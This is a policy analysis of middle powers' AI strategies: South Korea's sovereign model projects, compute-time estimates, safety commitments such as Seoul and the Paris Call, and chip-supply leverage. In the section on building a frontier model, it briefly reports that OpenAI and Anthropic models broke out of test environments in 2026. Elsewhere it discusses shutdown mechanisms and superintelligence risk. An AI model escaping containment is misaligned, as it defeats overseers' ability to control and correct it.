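South Korea has two projects to build its own large models. The older one, the national AI foundation model project, began in 2025 as a competition that eliminates the weakest teams. It originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the leading global models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Each finalist can get 1,000 processors for 2027.

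The cut-off directly affected this work. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said South Korea would train its existing models on security data to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of 2026. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) connects the plan to the American restrictions. A specialised model is a realistic backup for KISA because it only has to do one kind of work well.

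The newer frontier project is much larger. It is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of government money, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The plan includes:

- 3.9 trillion won to provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors
- 0.8 trillion won to buy training data

The first item is 390 million won (about $289,000) per processor, so it probably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. The government would take shares in return for its investment, possibly in a company set up by several developers, and private participants would have to match that investment. Finalists from the older competition could choose to join.

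The project's stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said the government and companies agreed that competition had entered a new phase when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. The project is therefore a response to Mythos's abilities as well as to the later loss of access.

### How long 10,000 processors would need to reach 10^26 FLOP

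The time the project would need to reach South Korea's own threshold for safety duties is:

time = 10^26 ÷ (number of processors × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that training achieves after delays such as waiting for data from other processors. The table is based on assumptions of 35% utilisation and peak speeds of about 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 with less precise 8-bit numbers.

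| Number format | Useful speed of 10,000 processors (FLOP per second) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^19 | About 83 days |
| 8-bit | 6.1 × 10^19 | About 19 days |

If utilisation were halved, both times would double. The developers would also need processors for experiments, later training and serving users, so the main run might not get all 10,000. Even so, the project could plausibly cross the South Korean threshold within a year of getting its processors.

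That would not make its model as good as the best American ones, which may have used far more compute and better methods. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the frontier will have advanced by next year and that the government must define what it wants to achieve. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that both projects were needed, because companies would probably prefer a successful frontier model to the older project's models.

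### The case for importing

In an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, Leicht argues that they cannot build frontier models and should not try. They lack the money, energy, chips and talent of the leaders, and even their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity America had the year before. He thinks a failing national project is especially dangerous because it fails slowly. Officials who have invested in one are tempted to wait another year, and may force ministries and companies to use its inferior products.

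He proposes "compute for access" instead. A country would make a long-term, government-backed agreement with labs, often tied to data centres it hosts, that guarantees terms for its public bodies and companies. The agreement should deal with three risks:

| Risk | Leicht's main remedy |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers weaker models | Make it easy to switch suppliers |
| The supplier has too little computing power and serves others first | Buy from data centres in several places, including some at home |
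| The supplier or its government cuts off access | Run the most sensitive uses in secure domestic centres and keep a weaker allied model as a backup |

Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The June order was narrower and ended quickly, but it showed that Washington would accept some of that damage over a problem with one company. The order also led some European lawmakers to call American control over access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

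Contracts with Anthropic would not have protected customers in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised them. Only an agreement with the American government could have offered real protection, for example by exempting bodies such as KISA or requiring notice before a ban. A data centre in Seoul would not solve the problem by itself, because the order covered exports and an American lab would still have to follow its government's instructions about its model.

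The next cut-off might also last longer. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so the order hurt American customers too, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and to review their access controls. If labs can reliably identify foreign users, the government could shut them out for months without affecting American voters.

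### The case for building

A national model can keep running when access to a foreign one is cut off. Building one also gives developers skills that a country cannot get by subscribing to foreign models, including the ability to judge what imported models can do. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, responded to the cut-off by calling for both international cooperation and domestic capability. Lim agreed that the foundation model project could strengthen the domestic industry but thought replacing the leading global models would be extremely difficult.

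South Korea aims to match Chinese open-source models, but it can already download those models, and no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. The 4.7 trillion won would mainly buy a model whose training South Koreans control and whose security they can check more thoroughly. This may be worth a lot for defence or power grids but very little for a company that wants help with spreadsheets. Future Chinese models could also become unavailable, since Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep releasing their best models once other countries depend on them.

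The evidence better supports South Korea importing most frontier AI and keeping a smaller domestic backup for essential uses. The planned cybersecurity model fits this approach. The frontier project is harder to justify as insurance, because it costs far more and still wouldn't replace the strongest American models. It is easier to defend as an investment in skills and industry, but then the government should compare it with other ways of spending the money.

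### What each choice would do for safety

Guaranteed access can conflict with safety, because somebody has to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous. A contract that guaranteed service in all circumstances would obstruct this. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Middle powers could instead ask Washington to apply the same safety test to domestic and allied users. Washington did not do this in June, when its order was aimed only at foreigners.

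Importing American models avoids adding another frontier developer, but it leaves a country dependent on the labs' own safety work and gives its officials a reason to avoid disputes with the companies whose models they need. An access agreement could address these problems by including incident reports and time for the national safety institute to test new models. The June terms gave such benefits only to the United States.

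Building a new frontier model would add another developer that has to protect its weights from theft and contain its models during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much more experience, both had models break out of test environments in 2026. A new developer under pressure to catch up might spend less time on these precautions. If it released its weights openly, as its Chinese rivals do, nobody could recall them after discovering a fault.

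The danger this adds depends on how well the project succeeds. A model that only matched existing open ones would give attackers little they did not already have. A model near the frontier would be more useful to South Korea and more dangerous if it escaped or leaked. Even the cybersecurity model needs care, because its ability to find flaws for defenders would also help attackers.

A domestic lab would have a clear advantage for safety research because South Korea's institute could study checkpoints and training records without asking a company in California, and learn what to look for in foreign models. But the science ministry would be responsible for the developer's funding, its regulator and the institute that tests its models. The government would also own shares in the project, so it would lose money if a bad test result delayed a release. Independent evaluators with a right to publish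 their findings would reduce this conflict of interest.

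## International agreements and coalitions

Governments that cannot compel a foreign lab to act can still negotiate with it or with other governments. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have each launched or hosted international agreements on AI since 2023. None of these agreements is legally binding, so their effect depends on who signs, whether anyone checks compliance and what the signatories do afterwards.

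### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. That October the G7 leaders published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include assessing risks before and after release, publishing what models can and cannot do, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code does not set risk thresholds.

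Reporting began in February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire based on the code. The questionnaire covers seven subjects, including risk evaluation, security and internal governance. The OECD publishes companies' answers without verifying them. The first round, in April 2025, produced 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and at least seven Japanese companies, including NTT and SoftBank, took part, but Meta and xAI did not.

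The reports let outsiders compare how two labs describe their red teaming. They are weak evidence of what the labs do, because a company can answer vaguely or leave out a failure without penalty. The code probably matters more as a source for other rules. Japan's AI Act, for example, requires the government's guidelines to follow international norms, and the code is one that Japanese diplomats helped write.

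In May 2024 Japan also created a Friends Group for governments that support the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, including South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan.

### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, agreed with the EU to work on identifying thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

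The companies went further than the governments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep its models below it, and what the company would do if a model crossed it. If a company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

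A company might set a threshold at the point where a model gives someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and the governments did not appoint anyone to check them.

METR, the American evaluation group, kept a count anyway. In 2025 it listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies.

| Status in METR's 2025 count | Companies | Number |
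|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 9 |
| No framework listed | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 8 |

The first three frameworks came out before the summit, so they can't be credited to it. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and Google released its own only days before the meeting. But most of the other nine companies published theirs around the February 2025 deadline, which suggests that the promise affected them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was among the earliest to publish. Samsung, the largest company in the host country, was not on METR's list, although it was not training models near the frontier.

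Some companies published a framework but did not fully keep the promise. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, missed its own date for finishing it and published a final version in August 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit, later scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. Most companies did not put a number on the risk they would accept or specify which abilities would make them pause development.

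Several labs have also loosened their promises or been accused of breaking them:

- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.
- In August 2025 about 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google disputed this.
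- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes affect the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. A threshold does little to constrain a company that can move it when a rival gets ahead, which is also when the company has the most to lose by stopping.

The requirement to have a framework has lasted better, because larger jurisdictions made it law. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have one. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026. Developers can weaken their frameworks under the Californian law, but they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires risk assessments but not a published framework with thresholds.

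None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's list. But in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed in Seoul, published a framework with its own warning levels and red lines.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, which most civilian AI laws do not cover. The Dutch government hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as its partner. South Korea hosted the second in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026.

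| Summit | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries backed a call for responsible military use | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries backed a "blueprint for action" | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 countries backed a list of principles | No | No |

The first text asked governments to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither set up inspections or required governments to report on their weapons, so no one can tell from public evidence whether any army has changed a system because of them.

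The falling support is discouraging, though more detailed texts are also harder for countries to sign. The two hosts had more success at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted their resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two in December 2024. The resolution kept the subject on the UN's agenda but did not limit any weapon.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is the coalition in which chip production matters most. Its members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the seven original signatories, with the United States, Britain, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the coalition had 25 signatories.

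The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. The government said it had waited so that it could move together with its European partners, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch trade minister lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip, so joining did not mean accepting American export policy.

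The position of Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, is less clear. It was a special guest at the first summit, according to Asia Times. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the group after its June summit as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF counts 25 signatories, which matches the 24 countries and the EU, so Taiwan apparently takes part without having signed.

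The Pax Silica declaration contains no frontier safety provision. It does not require labs to test models or report incidents, or let members withhold chips from labs that refuse. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports that the signatories want to build "trusted technology ecosystems", which include data centres and foundational models, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. "Trusted" here describes who supplies and controls the technology, so a model from a trusted country could still help a user build a weapon.

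In June 2026, 35 governments signed a second document, which deals directly with AI policy. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that they also agreed to cooperate on chip supplies and expand access to computing power. An American official had earlier described the approach as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

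Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) confirms that Japan signed this statement. Five months after signing, the Japanese government outlined penalties for frontier developers. The statement evidently did not stop Japan from planning stricter rules, though the US government could quote it if it objects to them.

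The main declaration is not binding either. The European Commission confirmed this, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Bean, who supports the initiative, sees few tangible results so far. His examples are a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama.

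### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators. It also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when models reached certain capability thresholds.

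According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, including Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten. Japan and South Korea were not on the first list of backers, which remained open to others.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and labs together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, while developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut models down, "including during training and internal use".

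That last promise also applies to models that a lab uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not cover. Under the Paris Call, a lab should be able to stop such a model. But the lab does not have to prove to an inspector that its shutdown mechanism works, and the text does not specify when the lab must use it.

The commitments on testing weakened between the two documents. In September, heads of government asked for mandatory tests before release. In Paris, the labs agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, whereas no company had signed the September statement. Getting the companies to sign probably required weakening the text. The Call set no shared risk limits, and the French organisation CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI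 firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including the Netherlands, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. Canada had said its list was still being updated, so the Dutch list is probably more current. The Canadian version also omits verification, which the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that need urgent results.

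Britain wants to go further with a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks
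- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The British AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text or list of supporting countries.

Britain's choice of the G20 has one clear advantage over Paris, because the United States and China are both members. Japan and South Korea are also members, and the Netherlands is represented through the EU, but Taiwan has no representation. However, the G20 works by consensus, so either superpower could block the compact or insist on weaker wording.

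### Where the four countries stand

| Agreement | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | Friends Group | Founder | Outside | Friends Group |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Host and signatory | Signatory | Outside | Signatory |
| Military AI texts, 2023 and 2024 | Co-host, then host | Supporter | Outside | Host, then co-host |
| Pax Silica declaration | Original signatory | Original signatory | Takes part, apparently without signing | Signed June 2026 |
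| Call for Control | Not on first list | Not on first list | Not on first list | Signatory |
| Paris Call | Not listed | On the Dutch government's list | Not listed | Signatory |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | No public position; G20 member | No public position; G20 member | Outside the G20 | No public position; represented through the EU |

South Korea is absent from the two latest safety texts, even though the Paris Call names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. South Korea has not publicly explained its absence. It may have wanted to avoid friction with Washington, but Japan depends on the United States just as heavily and appears on the Dutch list.

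### Whether convening works without Washington and Beijing

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented his country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tran's argument about trusted go-betweens supports this role. A host country can choose the subject, invite the labs, circulate the first draft and set a deadline without having a frontier lab or a large market.

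The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that international agreements can work. Nine companies published safety frameworks after signing, and the EU and California later required something similar. American labs and researchers were already discussing such frameworks, but South Korea and Britain got companies from several countries to accept them at the same time. This may have made it easier for lawmakers to treat them as normal practice, though it is hard to know how much easier, since California might have passed the same law anyway.

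Labs can also sign without their home government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. Employees and journalists can then hold a company to its public promise, even if the US government takes no interest.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, agrees that Britain can lead but argues that it needs the United States and China to take part. The Seoul commitments show why, since South Korea had no means of holding OpenAI and Anthropic to their original promise when they later loosened their frameworks. By contrast, the American government got Anthropic to change its safeguards within weeks in June 2026, because it could keep the company's models off the market.

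The United States has also been building an alternative coalition, Pax Silica. According to Brussels Report, Jacob Helberg, the American official behind it, sees forums like the G7 and G20 as poorly suited to promoting AI innovation. If Washington prefers a coalition that it leads and that does not deal with frontier safety, middle powers will find it harder to bring the United States into one that does.

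An international AI agreement can be weak even when both the United States and China support it. In November 2025 South Korea hosted a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where leaders adopted a joint AI initiative with both countries' support. The initiative dealt mainly with innovation, skills and infrastructure, and did not commit labs to risk thresholds. The Seoul commitments were much more demanding, but far fewer governments backed them.

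Middle powers therefore seem most useful as early drafters. They can agree on precise language with a smaller group, test it on willing companies, and then persuade a jurisdiction with real power over the labs to adopt it. California and the EU have shown that this jurisdiction need not be Washington or Beijing. Language about thresholds was easy to adopt because it described a document that companies could write and regulators could ask for. The Paris Call promises to "recognize the value" of better incident reporting, which gives lawmakers much less to copy.

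Chip production has had little to do with which countries lead international efforts on AI safety. Norway, Finland, France and Britain took the initiative in 2026, though none has a position in the chip supply chain comparable to Taiwan's or South Korea's. Chip production did help the four chip-producing countries get invited to Pax Silica, but that dealt with supply, not model safety.

### Taiwan's absence

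Taiwan is the clearest example of a major chip producer without a seat in AI safety talks. China opposes its participation in international bodies, and Taiwan does not belong to the OECD, the G20 or the network of safety institutes. No Taiwanese leader signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

If the Paris signatories set up a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, Taiwan might hear about a threat to its factories later than Norway would. Other governments could also miss useful evidence from Taiwanese companies about attacks on chip production.

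APEC is a partial exception, because Taiwan belongs to it under the name "Chinese Taipei" and could join the AI initiative that South Korea negotiated there. Taiwan can also copy an agreement's terms, such as the Seoul requirement for published frameworks, into its own rules without anyone's permission.

Canada's list for the Paris Call includes governments, companies and four civil society organisations, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. If the organisers accepted a Taiwanese company or research institute on the same basis, it could contribute test results and learn from others without raising the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

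## Whether supply-chain control can be used to demand safety

No government is publicly known to have withheld chips, memory or chipmaking machines to make AI safer. Some AI safety groups want middle powers to be ready to do so. Others want to use the chip supply chain to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. This would work only if both countries wanted such an agreement.

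### Three uses of a chokepoint

A government could withhold supplies until frontier labs or their home governments accepted its terms. For example, the Netherlands could refuse all export licences for EUV machines until American labs let outside experts test every model before release. A lab would have less computing power only after TSMC had gone without new machines and Nvidia had received fewer chips than it had planned. South Korean memory is closer to the labs in the supply chain, because it goes into the same package as the processor.

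A government could also keep allowing exports but attach a condition to each sale. South Korea might license exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only for processors whose users report serious incidents to a safety institute. SK hynix would put the condition in its contract with Nvidia, Nvidia would pass it on to cloud companies, and they would pass it on to the labs. If a lab broke the rule, the government could refuse the next licence. The condition would be hard to enforce because the memory is hard to trace. SK hynix does not know which lab will use a particular stack, and a cloud company could move the lab to processors it had bought earlier.

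During a shortage, refusing to sell memory to one customer costs the seller little because another will buy it. Refusal would work best against a company such as Google, which both designs its own processors and trains frontier models. It would be harder to use against a lab that rents computing power from several owners.

Finally, chip producers could help verify an agreement instead of applying pressure. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of new models, records from TSMC and the memory makers could help show how many AI processors existed and who had them. Exports would continue as long as both sides kept the agreement.

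### The ControlAI and Conjecture proposal

The most detailed plan for withholding supplies comes from the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture. They want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), even if neither superpower cooperates at first.

The plan follows from their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. A middle power could ally with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no protection if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty.

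Under the proposed treaty, members would accept limits on dangerous AI research and inspections to check them. They would put pressure on countries outside the treaty in several ways:

- export controls on hardware and software used for AI
- restrictions on importing AI services from non-members
- penalties that rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation as a country's research becomes more dangerous
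- a right to treat the most dangerous research as an imminent armed attack, and so to act in self-defence

The treaty would set the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would impose it together. A superpower would know what to expect and could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands together have about 7% of output and less than 3% of the population. Adding the rest of the EU would raise those shares to about 24% and 8%. To meet the population threshold, the coalition would need India or several other populous countries, most of which have little control over chip supplies.

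The organisations expect the pressure to grow as more countries join. Eventually each superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining first, and the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone. They admit that timing is critical, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory.

### Leicht's objections and the authors' answers

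Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take for middle powers to control AI development, but he considers the plan unworkable. It requires countries with very different politics to risk everything, with no way to back out gradually. Any member could win large rewards from a superpower by deserting the others.

He also expects the United States to retaliate, and he thinks Americans would be rightly offended by attempts to regulate their economy without their consent. Governments short of money and worried about their own standing would not want to use their limited influence on a global mission. He warns that if the plan became prominent, officials might stop listening to safety advocates on subjects where they could help, such as defending against misuse. His doubts about domestic AI laws also rest on a fear of American retaliation.

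Leicht writes that countries with a large role in chip production could try to halt AI development, but that using their position this way would be "economically suicidal". They might still do it if AI damaged their economies badly enough. In *The Awareness Gap*, he describes export controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move" for a country that has missed out on the benefits of AI.

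One of the proposal's authors, replying online to similar objections from another critic, conceded that the United States could pressure members one at a time and that the first version did not deal with this. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, and argued that sanctions could slow the superpowers' AI programmes even if they did not stop them, giving middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

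The author's main answer was that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy its country would not leave the coalition for lower tariffs. The argument is logical, but few governments seem to believe this. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, reports that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers rarely focus on shared catastrophic risks. Governments worry more about depending on foreign companies, and the June cut-off strengthened that worry. They would therefore probably use any leverage to secure access to models before using it to demand safety.

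### How soon a halt would be felt

A threat puts little pressure on a lab if its effects are a year away. The table gives only rough estimates of this delay for a complete halt in supply, because companies do not publish all their inventories.

| Supply that stops | When AI companies would start to get fewer new processors | What delays the effect |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | After 9 to 18 months | Installed machines keep working, and new ones take months to set up |
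| Servicing and spare parts for EUV machines | After a few weeks to 6 months | Chipmakers have their own technicians and some spare parts |
| Finished wafers from TSMC | After 1 to 3 months | Some chips are already in packaging or in servers awaiting delivery |
| HBM | After 1 to 3 months | Packaging plants hold some memory in stock |

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an article by a former head of policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute. If chipmakers already had 350 machines, a year without deliveries would leave them with 350 instead of 420, a sixth fewer than planned, but they could still make as many chips as before.

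If ASML stopped servicing its machines, current production would fall. If 3% of the machines became unusable each month without ASML's help, about a sixth would be idle after six months (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* mentions hundreds of DUV machines in China, which would also be vulnerable to a loss of service.

A ban on exporting finished wafers would act faster than a production halt and would be easier to reverse. If Taiwan let TSMC keep working but stopped shipments, the chips would pile up and could ship as soon as the government reached a deal. If TSMC stopped production, its customers would have to wait about three months after a restart, because an advanced wafer takes roughly that long to make.

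Withholding supplies in any of these ways can slow the growth of computing power, but it cannot stop a lab from training its next model on the processors it already has. By the slower 16-bit estimate, a lab with 100,000 processors like those South Korea plans to buy could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

### Two conditions for a threat to work

Withholding supplies can force a lab to meet a safety demand only if the lab would lose more by refusing than by complying. Withholding memory might persuade a lab to publish an incident report, since it would lose little by doing so, but is much less likely to make it abandon a model worth billions of dollars. A lab also loses less by refusing if it can find another supplier or wait.

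The country making the threat must also prefer carrying it out to backing down. Otherwise the target can refuse and expect nothing to happen. A country that carries out its threat loses export income and risks retaliation, while one that backs down loses credibility and whatever it hoped to gain from the demand.

Dutch threats to withhold EUV machines probably fail on the second condition. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea provided about half of ASML's sales in 2025. Casteels (2026) reports in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that Europe provided less than 1%, so ASML could not replace those sales at home. He also argues that the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would find it to do without Dutch consent.

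Dylan tested the idea of Dutch leverage by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about their 2022 to 2024 talks on DUV exports. The Americans considered overriding the Dutch with the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

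The interviews are good evidence that ASML alone gave the Dutch little protection, although they covered one negotiation and relied on officials' memories. The Dutch were also trying to limit an American demand rather than make their own. Dylan concludes that a middle power must have a product that is hard to replace, lose less than its opponent from a halt in supply, and be able to withstand escalation. Withstanding escalation is especially difficult for countries that depend on the United States for defence.

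### A hypothetical: acting alone and in a coalition

Suppose three countries make the world's entire supply of a component that AI processors need. In this invented example, Country A makes 50%, B makes 30% and C makes 20%. B could raise its output to 50% of normal world supply, but A and C have no spare capacity. All three countries want the United States to make its labs delay every new model for six months of safety tests.

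Complying would cost the United States $80 billion. Losing the whole supply for six months would cost it $100 billion, and a partial loss would cost proportionately less. The United States can also offer coalition member B benefits worth $20 billion to leave the coalition.

| Who stops exporting | Missing supply | American cost of refusing | American choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone; B increases output | 30% | $30 billion | Refuse |
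| A, B and C | 100% | $100 billion | Comply |
| A and C; B deserts and increases output | 50% | $70 billion, including the offer to B | Refuse |

Country A's threat fails both conditions. The United States would lose $30 billion if A carried out the threat, which is less than the $80 billion it would lose by complying. Carrying out the threat would cost A $25 billion in sales and $20 billion through American retaliation, which might include higher tariffs or a ban on using American models. Backing down would cost A only $15 billion in lost credibility, so the United States has good reason to think A is bluffing.

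Now suppose the three countries sign a treaty that imposes a $40 billion fine on any country that backs down. Backing down would then cost A $55 billion, more than the $45 billion it would lose by carrying out the threat, so A would carry it out.

If B stays in the coalition, it loses $15 billion in sales and $12 billion through retaliation, a total of $27 billion. If it deserts, it gains $10 billion from extra sales and $20 billion from the American offer but pays the $40 billion fine, for a net loss of $10 billion. B therefore deserts. To keep B in the coalition, the fine would have to exceed $57 billion, and A and C would need some way to collect it.

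If p is the probability that B stays, refusing costs the United States an average of 100p + 70(1 − p) billion dollars, which is more than the $80 billion cost of complying when p is above one third. A coalition could therefore succeed even if the United States thought it would probably break up, but in this example the United States can work out that B will leave.

If the three countries instead asked only for incident reports, which would cost American labs $1 billion, even country A's halt would hurt the United States more than complying. Country A would still lose too much by stopping all its exports, but it could refuse a licence to one company and sell the components to others. Conditions on individual sales are therefore more credible than a general halt, provided the demands are modest.

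### Japan's restrictions on chip chemicals in 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Exporters now needed a licence for each contract instead of a general one. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that people in the industry feared a licence might take three months or more. Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

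Japan said South Korea had failed to control the resale of sensitive goods. Japan's export controls also followed a South Korean court's order that Japanese companies compensate victims of wartime forced labour. SCMP reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, denied the controls were retaliation but mentioned South Korea's failure to resolve the labour dispute when explaining them.

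The effects varied greatly by material. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compared the restricted exports with other trade to estimate the controls' effects. It found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 87.9%, with no such fall for the other two materials. Japan had supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018 but only 32% of its hydrogen fluoride imports. Japan therefore kept supplying the material on which South Korea depended most, and in December it allowed three-year general licences for some photoresist sales.

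South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and found new suppliers, buying more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan and more photoresist from Belgium. In August 2019 the government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to make strategic products at home. It also said it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, then suspended that decision in November under American pressure.

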